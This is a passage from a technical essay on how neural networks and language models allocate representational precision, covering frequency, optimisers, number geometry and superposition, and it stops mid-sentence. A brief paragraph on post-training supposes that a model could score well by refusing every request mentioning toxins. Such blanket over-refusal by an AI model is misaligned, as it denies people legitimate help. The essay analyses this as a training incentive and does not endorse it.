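Researchers can control all of these factors in an artificial network. In *The geometry of efficient codes*, D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2025) used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short, noisy code and then reconstructs the image from it. Each image was 13 pixels square and contained two vertical bars, one in the upper half and one in the lower, each in one of 13 positions.

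Capacity here means the amount of information in the code, which they capped at values from 0.3 to 10 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If all 169 combinations of positions are equally common, identifying one takes about 5.1 nats, so the caps ranged from far too little to more than enough.

With balanced data and 10 nats, the network encoded the position of each bar separately and smoothly. At 0.3 nats, similar images collapsed into four clusters, one for each combination of left and right.

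The researchers then made images with the lower bar on the left ten times as common as those with it on the right. At 10 nats, the distances between images in the code changed little, although the network used four channels instead of two. At 0.3 nats, the code tracked the lower bar only when it was on the left. The network reconstructed rare images as common ones rather than as a blur, drawing the lower bar at position 3, in the middle of the left half.

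In a second experiment, D'Amato and colleagues balanced the data again but also had the network answer a question about each image. One question was whether the upper bar was to the left of the lower bar or level with it. At a capacity of 10 nats, one channel carried the answer and another carried further detail for the reconstruction. At 0.3 nats, the code retained only the answer, and the images collapsed into two clusters. Adding a question made the reconstructions worse at every capacity.

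Another question was whether the bars were exactly aligned, which is true of only 13 of the 169 combinations. The original network's code contained each bar's position, which was enough to determine alignment, but a linear classifier couldn't read the answer from the code. When the researchers trained the code and the classifier together at high capacity, the network developed a nearly on-off channel for alignment because the loss depended on it.

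These results agree with the weighted rule, but they don't test its central trade-off. To test it, the researchers would have had to make some images rare, give the network a task that depended on them, and measure how large a weight would offset a given rarity.

### What takes the place of the weight in a language model

In pretraining, the closest thing to $w$ is how much a concept improves prediction. Because the loss is an average over tokens, a concept that saves $g$ bits on a fraction $f$ of them lowers it by $fg$. A rare concept can therefore outcompete a more common one if it is informative enough. For example, a concept that saves 2 bits on one token in 10,000 lowers the loss twice as much as one that is ten times as common but saves only 0.1 bits.

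There is a practical limit to how much a concept can reduce a model's loss on a token. A model that spread its guesses evenly over 100,000 possible tokens would have a loss of about 16.6 bits per token, so from that starting point no concept could reduce the loss by more than 16.6 bits. To have 1,000 times the weight of a concept that reduces the loss by 0.1 bits, a concept would have to reduce it by 100 bits, which is well over the limit.

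Neither $f$ nor $g$ depends on how dangerous an input is. Simplified models of superposition often include an explicit importance term, but the standard pretraining loss has none. If a liar and an honest person would write the same next sentence, telling them apart does not reduce the loss on that sentence, however much the difference matters to the reader. It reduces the loss only when the later text differs, for instance because the story reveals the lie.

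The frequency of a topic in training text already partly reflects its importance, because people write more about what interests them. For example, they write about murder far more often than they commit it. Developers can also change how much a document counts by repeating or removing it. Repeating a document ten times has about the same effect on the average loss as giving its tokens a weight of 10, and removing it gives them a weight of zero.

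All of this follows from the form of the loss, which tells us about the pressure on a model during training but doesn't measure what any language model represents. The experiments above involved insects, people and small networks. Schaffner and colleagues do draw a similar conclusion about AI, noting that accurate prediction, the aim in recent generative models, won't necessarily match the aims of organisms.

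Post-training can directly penalize a model for answering dangerous requests. If the penalty is large, separating these requests from harmless ones becomes valuable. By the logic of the salt example, this should sharpen the code mainly around borderline requests, where a small misjudgement changes the reward, but only if refusing harmless requests is penalized too. If refusing a harmless question about toxins doesn't reduce the reward, a model can do well by refusing everything that mentions toxins, without a precise concept of danger. This is also an inference.

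In an experiment by Schaffner and colleagues, later training repaired an earlier omission only when it could change the network's early layers. They trained a small network on the tilt task for accuracy, froze its early layers, and retrained the rest for reward. This network earned less reward than one trained for reward from the start, and making its later layers larger didn't help. The gap disappeared once they let the early layers change as well.

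If a language model's early layers had dropped a safety-relevant distinction, post-training that changed only its later layers might likewise be unable to recover it. The analogy is loose, though, because the small network passed everything through a bottleneck of four numbers with noise deliberately added. A language model's layers are much wider and normally add no such noise, and post-training can adjust all of them.

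The lack of a safety weight also matters only where capacity is scarce. In the simulations by D'Amato and colleagues, a tenfold imbalance in frequency erased the position of the lower bar in rare images when capacity was 0.3 nats. At 10 nats, the same imbalance left the rare images nearly as distinct as before. A large language model could therefore represent a rare and dangerous concept well without any incentive to favour it, if doing so takes little capacity from anything else.

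## Why gradient descent learns common features first

Limited capacity can make a code favour common inputs, but Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues found in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (2022) that networks with spare capacity favour them too. They traced this effect to gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. At each step, gradient descent calculates the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to that parameter's gradient. Common features produce larger gradients, so the network learns them sooner, and training may stop before it has learned the rare ones equally well.

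### The oblique effect in image classifiers

Benjamin and colleagues examined three networks that had learned to name the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Two of them, VGG16 and ResNet18, slide small filters across the image. The third, a vision transformer, mostly does without such filters. The researchers showed each network a striped patch, rotated it very slightly, and measured how far the activations in each layer moved:

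$$D(\theta) = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta}\right)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$th activation and $\theta$ is the tilt. If one added independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 to every activation, $D$ would be the layer's Fisher information about the tilt. So $\sqrt{D}$ plays the same role for the layer as $\sqrt{J}$ does for neurons.

All three networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, as people are, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. Networks with random parameters didn't show it. After retraining on photographs rotated by 45 degrees, networks became more sensitive to diagonals and less sensitive to horizontals and verticals, but some of the old pattern remained. The researchers attributed part of this remainder to architecture. Some networks summarise the image in overlapping square windows, and this alone favours horizontal and vertical. (That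 is a little hard to square with the random networks, which had no such pattern. The researchers also didn't retrain the transformer, because of the expense.)

Hue is a cleaner test, because a square grid of pixels shouldn't favour any colour. ResNet18 was more sensitive to small changes in hue near the hues that occur more often in ImageNet. The researchers then trained another ResNet18 on photographs with every hue shifted 90 degrees around the colour wheel, and the peaks in sensitivity shifted correspondingly. This is good evidence that image statistics cause the pattern. However, each published curve comes from a single network, so the curves don't show how much the result varies between training runs.

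These results are puzzling if uneven precision comes from limited resources. The networks add no noise when they process an image, and their internal layers contain more numbers than the image has pixels. Large networks can even memorise millions of examples of random noise. Nothing obvious forces such a network to give up sensitivity to one hue to gain it for another.

### A network that copies its input

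To find another explanation, Benjamin and colleagues studied a much simpler network, trained only to reproduce small patches of natural images. It multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and training minimises the squared difference between $Wx$ and $x$. The identity matrix is a perfect solution because it leaves every input unchanged, and the network has enough parameters to represent it exactly.

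Any collection of patches has principal components, which are uncorrelated directions along which the patches vary. In natural images, the components with the most variance are coarse patterns of light and dark, and those with the least are fine detail. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of component $i$, and let $w_i$ be the fraction of it that the network reproduces. If the network starts at $W = 0$, each component develops independently, and half the average squared error is

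$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i (1 - w_i)^2$$

Gradient descent with very small steps moves $w_i$ at a speed equal to the downhill slope:

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \lambda_i (1 - w_i), \qquad w_i(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

Time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. At $t = 5$, $w_i$ has reached 0.99 for a component with variance 1 but only 0.05 for one with variance 0.01, which doesn't reach 0.99 until about $t = 500$. Since $w_i$ is how far the output moves when the input moves by one unit along component $i$, the network is about 20 times as sensitive to the stronger component at $t = 5$.

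Frequency enters through the variance, as in reverse water-filling, because rare features of a given size have low variance. (Features that are almost always present also have low variance, so "common features first" is really shorthand for "features that vary a lot first".)

In Benjamin and colleagues' derivation, $\lambda_i$ comes from the covariance matrix of the inputs, so it is the variance of the component, although they describe it in words as the standard deviation. The difference doesn't affect the order in which components are learned, but it does affect the size of the delay. A component with a hundredth of the variance takes 100 times as long to learn, whereas it would take only 10 times as long if the standard deviation set the rate.

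The apparent strength of the bias depends on when one measures it. At the start of training, the network in this example is 100 times as sensitive to the stronger component. The ratio falls to 4.6 shortly before $t = 25$ and is within 1 percent of equality by $t = 500$. The first two ratios also occur in efficient codes with a fixed number of distinguishable steps. If one value is 100 times as frequent as another, the code is 100 times as sensitive to the more frequent value when it maximises information, and 4.6 times as sensitive when it minimises squared error. The comparison is loose, because these codes divide sensitivity among values of a single quantity, while the network divides it among separate components. Still, someone who measured a half-trained network at the right moment could mistake it for a code that was optimal for either aim.

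The same model gives a rough account of how eyesight develops. Fine detail has little variance, so the network learned it late. Its acuity, measured by the finest stripes it could detect, improved roughly linearly with training, as children's acuity does with age. A match between two roughly linear trends is weak evidence about brains, but it raises the possibility that some of the human oblique effect reflects unfinished learning.

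### Deeper networks learn in stages

With more than one layer, the lag between strong and weak components becomes much sharper. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear operations. The network's response to a component is the product of two weights, one leading into the hidden layer and one leading out of it. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so when both are tiny, both grow very slowly. If the two weights are equal, their product $u$ follows

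$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value, $\tau$ is the inverse of the step size, and $s$ measures how strongly the component links input to output. The curve is a sigmoid, with a long flat stretch, a rapid rise and a plateau at $s$.

With $\tau = 1$ and $u_0 = 10^{-6}$, a component with $s = 1$ reaches half its final strength at about $t = 7$, and one with $s = 0.1$ at about $t = 58$. At $t = 10$, the stronger component has reached 99.8 percent of its final strength and the weaker one less than 0.01 percent. In the one-layer network, a component with a tenth of the variance would already be at 46 percent when the stronger one reached 99.8 percent. If training stops early, a deep network can therefore lack a weak feature almost entirely, even though more training would have produced it.

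Saxe and colleagues first rescaled the inputs so that every component had the same variance. Input variance therefore can't explain the order of learning in their equation, and $s$ sets the rate instead. In the copying task the output is the input, so $s$ is the variance. The two quantities come apart when the network has to predict a label:

| Layers of weights | Task | What sets the rate for a component |
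| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Copy the input | Its variance |
| Two | Copy the input | Its variance |
| One | Predict a label | Its average squared size in the input |
| Two, starting from tiny weights | Predict a label | How strongly it covaries with the label |

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, by Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), gives an example that compares one-layer and two-layer networks. Each class has probability $p$, and its inputs scatter around a class average of length $\mu$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The one-layer network learns a class at rate $\mu^2 p + \sigma^2$, and the two-layer network learns it at a rate proportional to $\mu p$. When $\sigma^2$ is much larger than the differences in $\mu^2 p$ between classes, the one-layer network learns all classes at nearly the same speed, while the two-layer network still learns the more frequent classes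 first.

In ordinary data, common features are often also more useful for the task, which alone could make a network learn them first. To separate the two causes, Benjamin and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network to sort striped images by tilt, with the most common tilts appearing three times as often as the rarest. They blanked out labels at random, more often for common tilts, so that every tilt provided the same total information about its label. The first layer still became more sensitive to the common tilts. When all tilts were equally frequent, the network became more sensitive to those with more reliable labels, so usefulness mattered too.

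We don't know how much of this theory carries over to large networks. Saxe and colleagues found that a small nonlinear network followed their predicted curves reasonably well on one task, but they expected this to vary between problems. A nonlinear network has no fixed set of components that develop independently, so we can't use the equations to predict exactly which features it will learn first. The equations also assume small initial weights.

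### Telling slow learning from limited capacity

In the linear examples so far, enough training removes the bias, but it can't remove a bias caused by limited capacity. Suppose the data contain ten components but the hidden layer has only four units. Saxe and colleagues show that such a network learns the four strongest components and none of the other six, however long it trains. Capacity here means the number of hidden dimensions, but longer training also wouldn't remove a limit on how many facts the parameters can store.

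A network may represent a rare feature badly because it learns the feature slowly or because its hidden layer is too narrow. A single measurement can't distinguish these causes, but changing the training can. More training should improve the representation if the cause is slow learning, but only widening the layer will help if it is too narrow.

One complication with this test is that "long enough" can be impractically long. In the copying network, a component with a millionth of another's variance takes a million times as many steps to learn, which is more training than any developer will pay for. A learning-speed bias that would eventually vanish may therefore persist in every model that anyone actually trains.

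As Benjamin and colleagues point out, the features a network has already learned may also do the task well enough to slow the learning of others. Learning a rare feature can then stall because the loss provides little pressure to learn it, even though the network has plenty of capacity left.

Finally, many training procedures include weight decay, a small penalty on large parameters. Adding a penalty of strength $\gamma$ to the copying example changes the end point from 1 to

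$$w_i(\infty) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \gamma}$$

The ImageNet experiments used $\gamma = 0.0001$. In the copying network, that value would leave a component with variance 0.01 at 99 percent, one with variance 0.0001 at 50 percent, and one with variance 0.000001 at 1 percent. This bias lasts however long training continues, and it has nothing to do with a shortage of dimensions. (The example illustrates the mechanism; the same number need not have the same effect in a deep classifier.)

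### The optimiser can remove much of the bias

More importantly, language models usually don't learn by plain gradient descent. The most widely used optimiser, Adam, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's recent slopes. A parameter with consistently small slopes can therefore move about as fast as one with large slopes.

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They sorted the tokens by frequency and divided them into groups that each made up about a tenth of the text. The model made little or no progress on the rarest tokens when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but it made progress on every group when trained with the Adam optimizer.

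Kunstner and colleagues' simplest explanation uses one parameter per class. If class $k$ has frequency $\pi_k$, each step of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \alpha\pi_k$, so rare classes improve slowly. Larger steps would speed them up but make training unstable on the most common class. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses the direction of each slope but ignores its size, so $\pi_k$ drops out. For a slightly more realistic classifier, they proved that the loss on a class falls as $1/(\pi_k t)$ over time $t$ under gradient descent, so a class 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency.

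They also produced the effect in images. They started with about 5,000 images of each handwritten digit, then added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying images and putting a barcode in the corner. The rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, even when it used all the data at every step, while Adam made progress on both halves. So the difficulty doesn't come from small batches that miss the rare classes.

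Later work mostly agrees. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, also trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and tracked its loss on the rarest 5 percent of tokens. That loss rose throughout training with SGD, but with AdamW, a variant of Adam, it rose briefly and then fell. The early rise probably occurs because the model first learns overall token frequencies, and so gives rare tokens less probability than they had at the start.

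Lezane and colleagues also studied a rare group that the labels don't mark. Their network had to tell plots of lodgepole pine from plots of any other forest type, including aspen, which made up 1.6 percent of the data. Early in training, accuracy on aspen was 64 percent with AdamW and 51 percent with SGD. The gap was smaller on the majority, at 91 to 88 percent. They also derived an upper bound on how long training can remain in a phase that always favours the majority. If a group's influence on the loss is $\psi$, this bound grows as $1/\psi^2$ for gradient descent but only as $1/\psi$ for sign descent, which suggests that the advantage of sign descent should grow roughly as $1/\psi$. In two regression datasets it grew as $1/\psi^{0.90}$ and $1/\psi^{0.37}$, so only the first was close to the predicted rate.

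A newer optimiser, Muon, goes further than Adam by treating each weight matrix as a whole. It splits the gradient into independent directions and takes a step of about the same size in each. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that, in their linear model, an idealised version of Muon learns all components at the same speed until each reaches its target. Gradient descent eventually reaches the same solution, so Muon's advantage comes earlier in training, as one would expect if the bias comes from learning speed. Weighting the loss towards rare classes also helps earlier in training. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reports that gradient descent on a simple model first learns features that separate the majority classes, and that reweighting makes it learn all features at about the same rate.

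Better results on rare outputs don't alone show that the internal representation has improved. Vasudeva and colleagues tested the representation more directly, using images that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, while the digit agreed with the label 95 percent of the time and was easier to learn. After training, the researchers froze each network and fitted a new linear classifier to its activations, using data in which the digit did not help predict the label. The classifier did much better on networks trained with Adam or Muon than on one trained with SGD. The optimiser therefore changed how well a linear classifier could use the photograph's features, though these were hard to learn rather than rare.

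Adam's correction has limits. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model on facts about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model learned the facts about frequently mentioned people well with every optimiser. For rarely mentioned people, SGD performed poorly, Adam did better, and Muon did better still.

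A simplified model in the same work suggests why. Sign descent learns facts evenly when they use separate coordinates, but it can be almost as uneven as gradient descent when their coordinates overlap. Adam rescales individual parameters, so it helps a rare fact most when that fact shares few parameters with other facts. Wang and colleagues also found that the gap between the best-learned and worst-learned facts grew and then shrank during training.

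Benjamin and colleagues retrained their ImageNet networks with SGD, so their results probably overstate the bias in language models, which are usually trained with Adam. But most of the evidence that Adam reduces this bias concerns tokens, facts and classes that the network has to output. A concept such as a speaker's insincerity has no token of its own, and it presumably shares parameters with many concepts that are more common. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that Adam might also help with rare features in the middle layers, but they didn't test this.

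### Building features from input statistics alone

Learning high-variance directions first is a good strategy only if those directions are useful. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) tested how useful they are by building an 11-layer image network without labels or gradient descent. Each layer applies a fixed set of edge-detecting filters, then passes on only the principal components with the most variance. The network learned from 10,000 photographs.

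To test whether people could make sense of the network's final features, the researchers showed volunteers a group of images that all activated one feature either strongly or weakly, then asked which of two other groups matched. People chose correctly 87 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for an untrained network and 96 percent for one trained on a million labelled images. The score fell to 60 percent when the researchers applied the compression only to the last layer, so stacking it across layers matters. People also recognised higher-variance features faster, though the correlation was modest (0.37).

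The compressed features were also a good starting point for learning to classify objects. When Passi and colleagues froze the first five layers and trained the rest with labels, accuracy fell only a little, but it fell a lot when they froze five random layers instead. They also used the networks to predict activity in the visual cortex of eight people looking at photographs. With only 1,000 training images, compression followed by training with labels gave better predictions than training with labels alone. With 10,000 images, the two methods predicted about equally well. The researchers conclude that compression alone isn't enough for strong classification or prediction of brain activity.

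So the statistics of the input can supply much of what a visual system needs, at least with some help from built-in edge detectors. The experiment doesn't show that gradient descent would find the same features, because the network computes its components directly and explicitly limits dimensions by discarding the rest. The recognition test also covered only the 50 features with the highest variance in each network, so it provides no evidence about low-variance features, which would usually include those for rare concepts.

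## Numbers, durations and distances inside language models

Numbers are a convenient test of efficient coding in language models because their frequency in text is easy to count. Small numbers are far more common than large ones. If the frequency of a number $n$ falls as $1/n$, as in the derivation of Weber's law, a model that maximises information should space numbers logarithmically.

### Logarithmic distances

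*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this mainly on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In a count of about 6 million whole numbers in web text, the frequency of a number $n$ fell roughly as $n^{-0.77}$, so a number ten times larger is about six times rarer.

The models read 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to one year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres, each in five short sentences. Cacioli averaged the activations over the sentences, measured how far apart the averages lay, and compared two predictions:

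$$d = a + b\,|n_1 - n_2| \qquad \text{or} \qquad d = a + b\,|\log n_1 - \log n_2|$$

The comparison covered 16 later layers in each model, and the logarithmic prediction fitted better than the linear one in all 96 combinations of model, layer and kind of magnitude. At the layers where the pattern for numbers was clearest in Llama, the logarithmic prediction accounted for 83 to 88 percent of the variation in distance, against 14 to 32 percent for the linear prediction. For durations, a power law with somewhat less compression often fitted better still. The logarithmic prediction also fitted better than the linear one in a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B.

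Frequency alone doesn't seem to produce this pattern. Cacioli matched the 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar frequency, and the distances between the nouns followed their meanings instead.

The match with efficient coding is also only approximate. If $\sqrt{J} \propto p$ and $p \propto n^{-0.77}$, adding up the distinguishable steps gives a position proportional to $n^{0.23}$, so the gap from 100 to 1,000 should be about 2.8 times as long as the gap from 1 to 10. A code that minimised squared error would make it about 30 times as long. Cacioli's fitted exponent was about 0.01, which makes the two gaps almost equal, so the models compress large numbers more than either rule predicts. Cacioli considers the frequencies close enough to $1/n$ and suggests that numbers may be compressed further because they share the activation space with many other features. But the study didn't change the frequencies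 and retrain a model, so the evidence that they cause the geometry is only correlational.

Cacioli's direct test of precision is hard to interpret. It defines precision as one divided by the distance between neighbouring test values, so values that lie closer together count as more precise, whereas Fisher information increases with that distance.

Sensitivity also depends on how much a representation varies. In animals, the spread of responses grows in proportion to the magnitude. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) found that in both Llama versions and Mistral, activations for larger numbers instead varied less across the five sentences. The variation correlated strongly with frequency in text (about 0.84), perhaps because common numbers appear in more varied contexts. Variation between sentences isn't random noise, so the comparison with animals is loose. Still, the result suggests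 that activations for a common concept aren't necessarily more tightly clustered than those for a rare one.

### Geometry without correct answers

Cacioli also asked the models which of two quantities was larger when they were written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5 percent of the time and Mistral 74.8 percent. Llama's accuracy rose from 75 percent when the quantities differed by 5 percent to 89 percent when one was three times the other, which is consistent with Weber's law. Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference.

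On durations and distances, both models scored between 47 and 50 percent, which is chance. Yet the logarithmic geometry was there for both.

The questions mixed units, which is a serious confound. A model comparing one year with 200 days has to convert units as well as compare sizes, and activations for equal magnitudes in different units were less alike than those for different magnitudes in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but didn't. Mixed units also weaken the evidence that the geometry is logarithmic. Short durations come in seconds and long ones in days or months, so a model that only put the units in order would look roughly logarithmic.

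In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) give better evidence that a model can hold information it doesn't use. They asked seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to compare numbers in different notations, such as $5.7 \times 10^2$ and 580. Linear probes identified the larger number from the activations 93 to 99 percent of the time, but the models' answers were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time. The larger GPT-4.1 answered 94 percent of the comparisons correctly, so the gap may be mostly a weakness of small models.

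Across the seven models, probe performance in the first three layers predicted how well the model answered, even though probes performed much better in later layers. Cacioli found a related pattern by shifting activations along a direction for logarithmic size while a model compared two quantities. At layer 5 of Llama, this shift changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as shifts in random directions. At layer 23, where the geometry was clearest, the shift had only 1.2 times the effect of random ones.

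The contrast was much weaker in Mistral, with ratios of 2.9 in an early layer and 2.3 in a late one. The direction was also poorly determined, because Cacioli fitted it to 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The later layers might use size along a different direction, or in a way that a linear shift doesn't affect. So the result shows that finding the clear geometry isn't evidence that the model uses it, but not that the geometry is useless.

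### Linear, digit-by-digit and periodic codes

Other researchers have described number codes as linear, digit-by-digit or periodic. Much of the apparent conflict between these descriptions and a logarithmic code comes from differences in what the studies measured.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes to predict $\log_2 n$ rather than the number $n$ itself. "Linear" describes how the probe reads the activations, so their result is compatible with logarithmic spacing. Cacioli says they found that linear targets worked better, but all their probes used logarithms. They also found a causal effect. When they shifted the activations in Mistral's middle layers along the direction for the result of an addition, the model gave a larger answer 73 percent of the time.

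The spacing found also depends on which direction in the model's activations is measured. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured spacing on a scale where 1 means logarithmic and 10 means even. Six models scored between 0.5 and 1.3 along the direction in which activations varied most, and between 1.2 and 15 along a direction chosen to match the numbers themselves.

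A direction for approximate size doesn't explain how models do exact arithmetic. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained a probe for each digit $t$ that maps the activations to a point on a circle:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

Together, these probes recovered every digit of a number about 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. Treating the whole number as one position on a circle recovered it less than 1 percent of the time. Reversing the activations along a digit's circle should change that digit by 5, turning 375 into 325, for example. This gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases and came close in about half, so Llama uses this digit-by-digit code, though probably not exclusively.

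The circle for the last digit is also a wave that repeats every ten numbers, so the digit-by-digit and periodic accounts overlap. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that eight models represent numbers with the same set of dominant waves. In most of the layers they tested, a probe built from such waves identified the exact number more than 90 percent of the time. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports an exception to the pattern, OLMo 2 32B.

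One activation vector can contain both a number's approximate size on a logarithmic scale and its exact digits. Cacioli's study was poorly suited to detecting the digits, because 16 of its 17 test numbers that are 10 or above end in zero. It would have searched for periodic structure only if the logarithmic fit had been poor.

A digit code can separate 873 from 874 about as well as 3 from 4. When Levy and Geva had Llama compare numbers that differed in one digit, it was right 94 percent of the time when the last digit differed and 92 percent when the hundreds digit did. Rarer, larger numbers may therefore have a coarser code for approximate size, as efficient coding would predict, without the model losing track of their exact values.

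### How much frequency explains on its own

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the training text, which Cacioli's study could not do. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from the vector that represents its token. A score of 0 means chance accuracy, and 100 means perfect accuracy.

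| Change to the training text | Score for the last digit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Numbers moved into other texts, keeping their order | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

All these models had clear periodic patterns in their number vectors, including the last one. The raw list of how often each number occurs has the same pattern. Frequency was therefore enough to produce the pattern, but not enough for a linear probe to recover the last digit. The pattern shows only that the vectors of numbers with different last digits differ on average. The groups still overlap if the vectors within each one vary too much.

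The model couldn't learn a usable code without data on which words and numbers appear together. Fu and colleagues didn't test logarithmic size in this way, so we don't know whether it also depends on co-occurrence.

### Months, years and places

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive geometry directly from co-occurrence. They start with word embeddings, a simple kind of language model that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from which words appear near each other. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ appear together, the model learns from

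$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

This is zero if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if more often. It compares $P_{ij}$ with $P_iP_j$, so making a word more common doesn't change it if all the word's co-occurrences rise in proportion. Training chooses vectors whose inner products approximate $M$.

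In Wikipedia, the value for a pair of months depends mainly on the time between them, so January and March have about the same value as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount barely changes the value.

A matrix with this symmetry on a repeating cycle always breaks down into sine and cosine waves. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the time between months, the slowest wave is the strongest. It rises and falls once a year and supplies the two main coordinates of each month's vector, a cosine and a sine, which place the twelve months on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples. When co-occurrence falls exponentially at a rate set by $\sigma$, the amplitude of wave $m$ for many evenly spaced points is

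$$a_m = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2m^2}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the second wave is about half as strong as the first.

Years don't repeat, so the same reasoning gives an open curve instead of a circle. For US states, it gives patterns that vary slowly across the map. The researchers found these shapes in word embeddings and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The curve for years had kinks around the two world wars, which take up an unusual amount of text on Wikipedia.

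The theory suggests another possible origin for the logarithmic geometry of numbers. If how often two numbers appear together depends on their ratio, then $M$ has translation symmetry in $\log n$, and the vectors will be logarithmically spaced even if precision isn't limited. Karkada and colleagues didn't test this for numbers, but it is a serious alternative to the efficient coding explanation.

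### Support from related words

Karkada and colleagues then set the value of $M$ for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. The new embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order.

The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". The vectors had 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, so they couldn't reproduce every entry of $M$ separately and instead captured patterns that many words share. Season is one of these patterns, and erasing 144 entries barely changes it. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

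Limited dimensions actually help here. In the idealised theory, vectors with enough dimensions would reproduce the erased entries exactly, and the circle would disappear.

How often a concept is explicitly mentioned in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can represent it. Writers may rarely say outright that a speaker is lying, but a model could still learn much of what lying involves from stories about bluffs, alibis and betrayals. For the same reason, deleting the sentences that state a relationship may not stop a model from learning it.

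This inference goes well beyond the experiment, which edited the statistics behind word embeddings and did not retrain a large language model. Months are also very common words, and the experiment left their co-occurrences with the rest of the vocabulary intact. A word that appears only five times co-occurs with few other words, so related words can contribute much less to its representation.

A model may also learn a concept's general category from related words more readily than its details. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the theory to categories such as organism, animal and bird. Words closer in the hierarchy appear together more often, and Nava and Wyart prove that in an idealised tree the strongest components separate broad groups, while weaker ones separate narrower groups. In word embeddings and Gemma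 2B, animals separated from plants first, then birds from fish. Finer distinctions, such as between daisy and poppy, depend on weaker components, which a model with few dimensions would lose first. A model might therefore learn from related words that an obscure chemical is a poison without learning how it differs from other poisons.

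## How more features than dimensions share a network's space

A linear network can learn only as many components as it has hidden units, but a network with nonlinear steps can exceed that limit through superposition, by letting feature directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, which means that an active feature also changes the readings of every feature whose direction it overlaps. The harm from interference depends heavily on how often features occur, so frequency affects which features get their own dimension, which share dimensions, and which the network leaves out.

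### A toy model

Nobody has a full list of the features in a language model, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each network compresses $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover the original values:

1. The input $x$ has one entry per feature. Entry $x_i$ is usually zero, meaning that the feature is absent, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
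2. The hidden layer computes $h = Wx$. Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, so $h$ is the sum of the directions of all active features, each multiplied by its value.
3. The output is $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ contains an adjustable offset, or bias, for each feature.
4. Training minimises the average of $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature $i$.

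For a single feature, the output is

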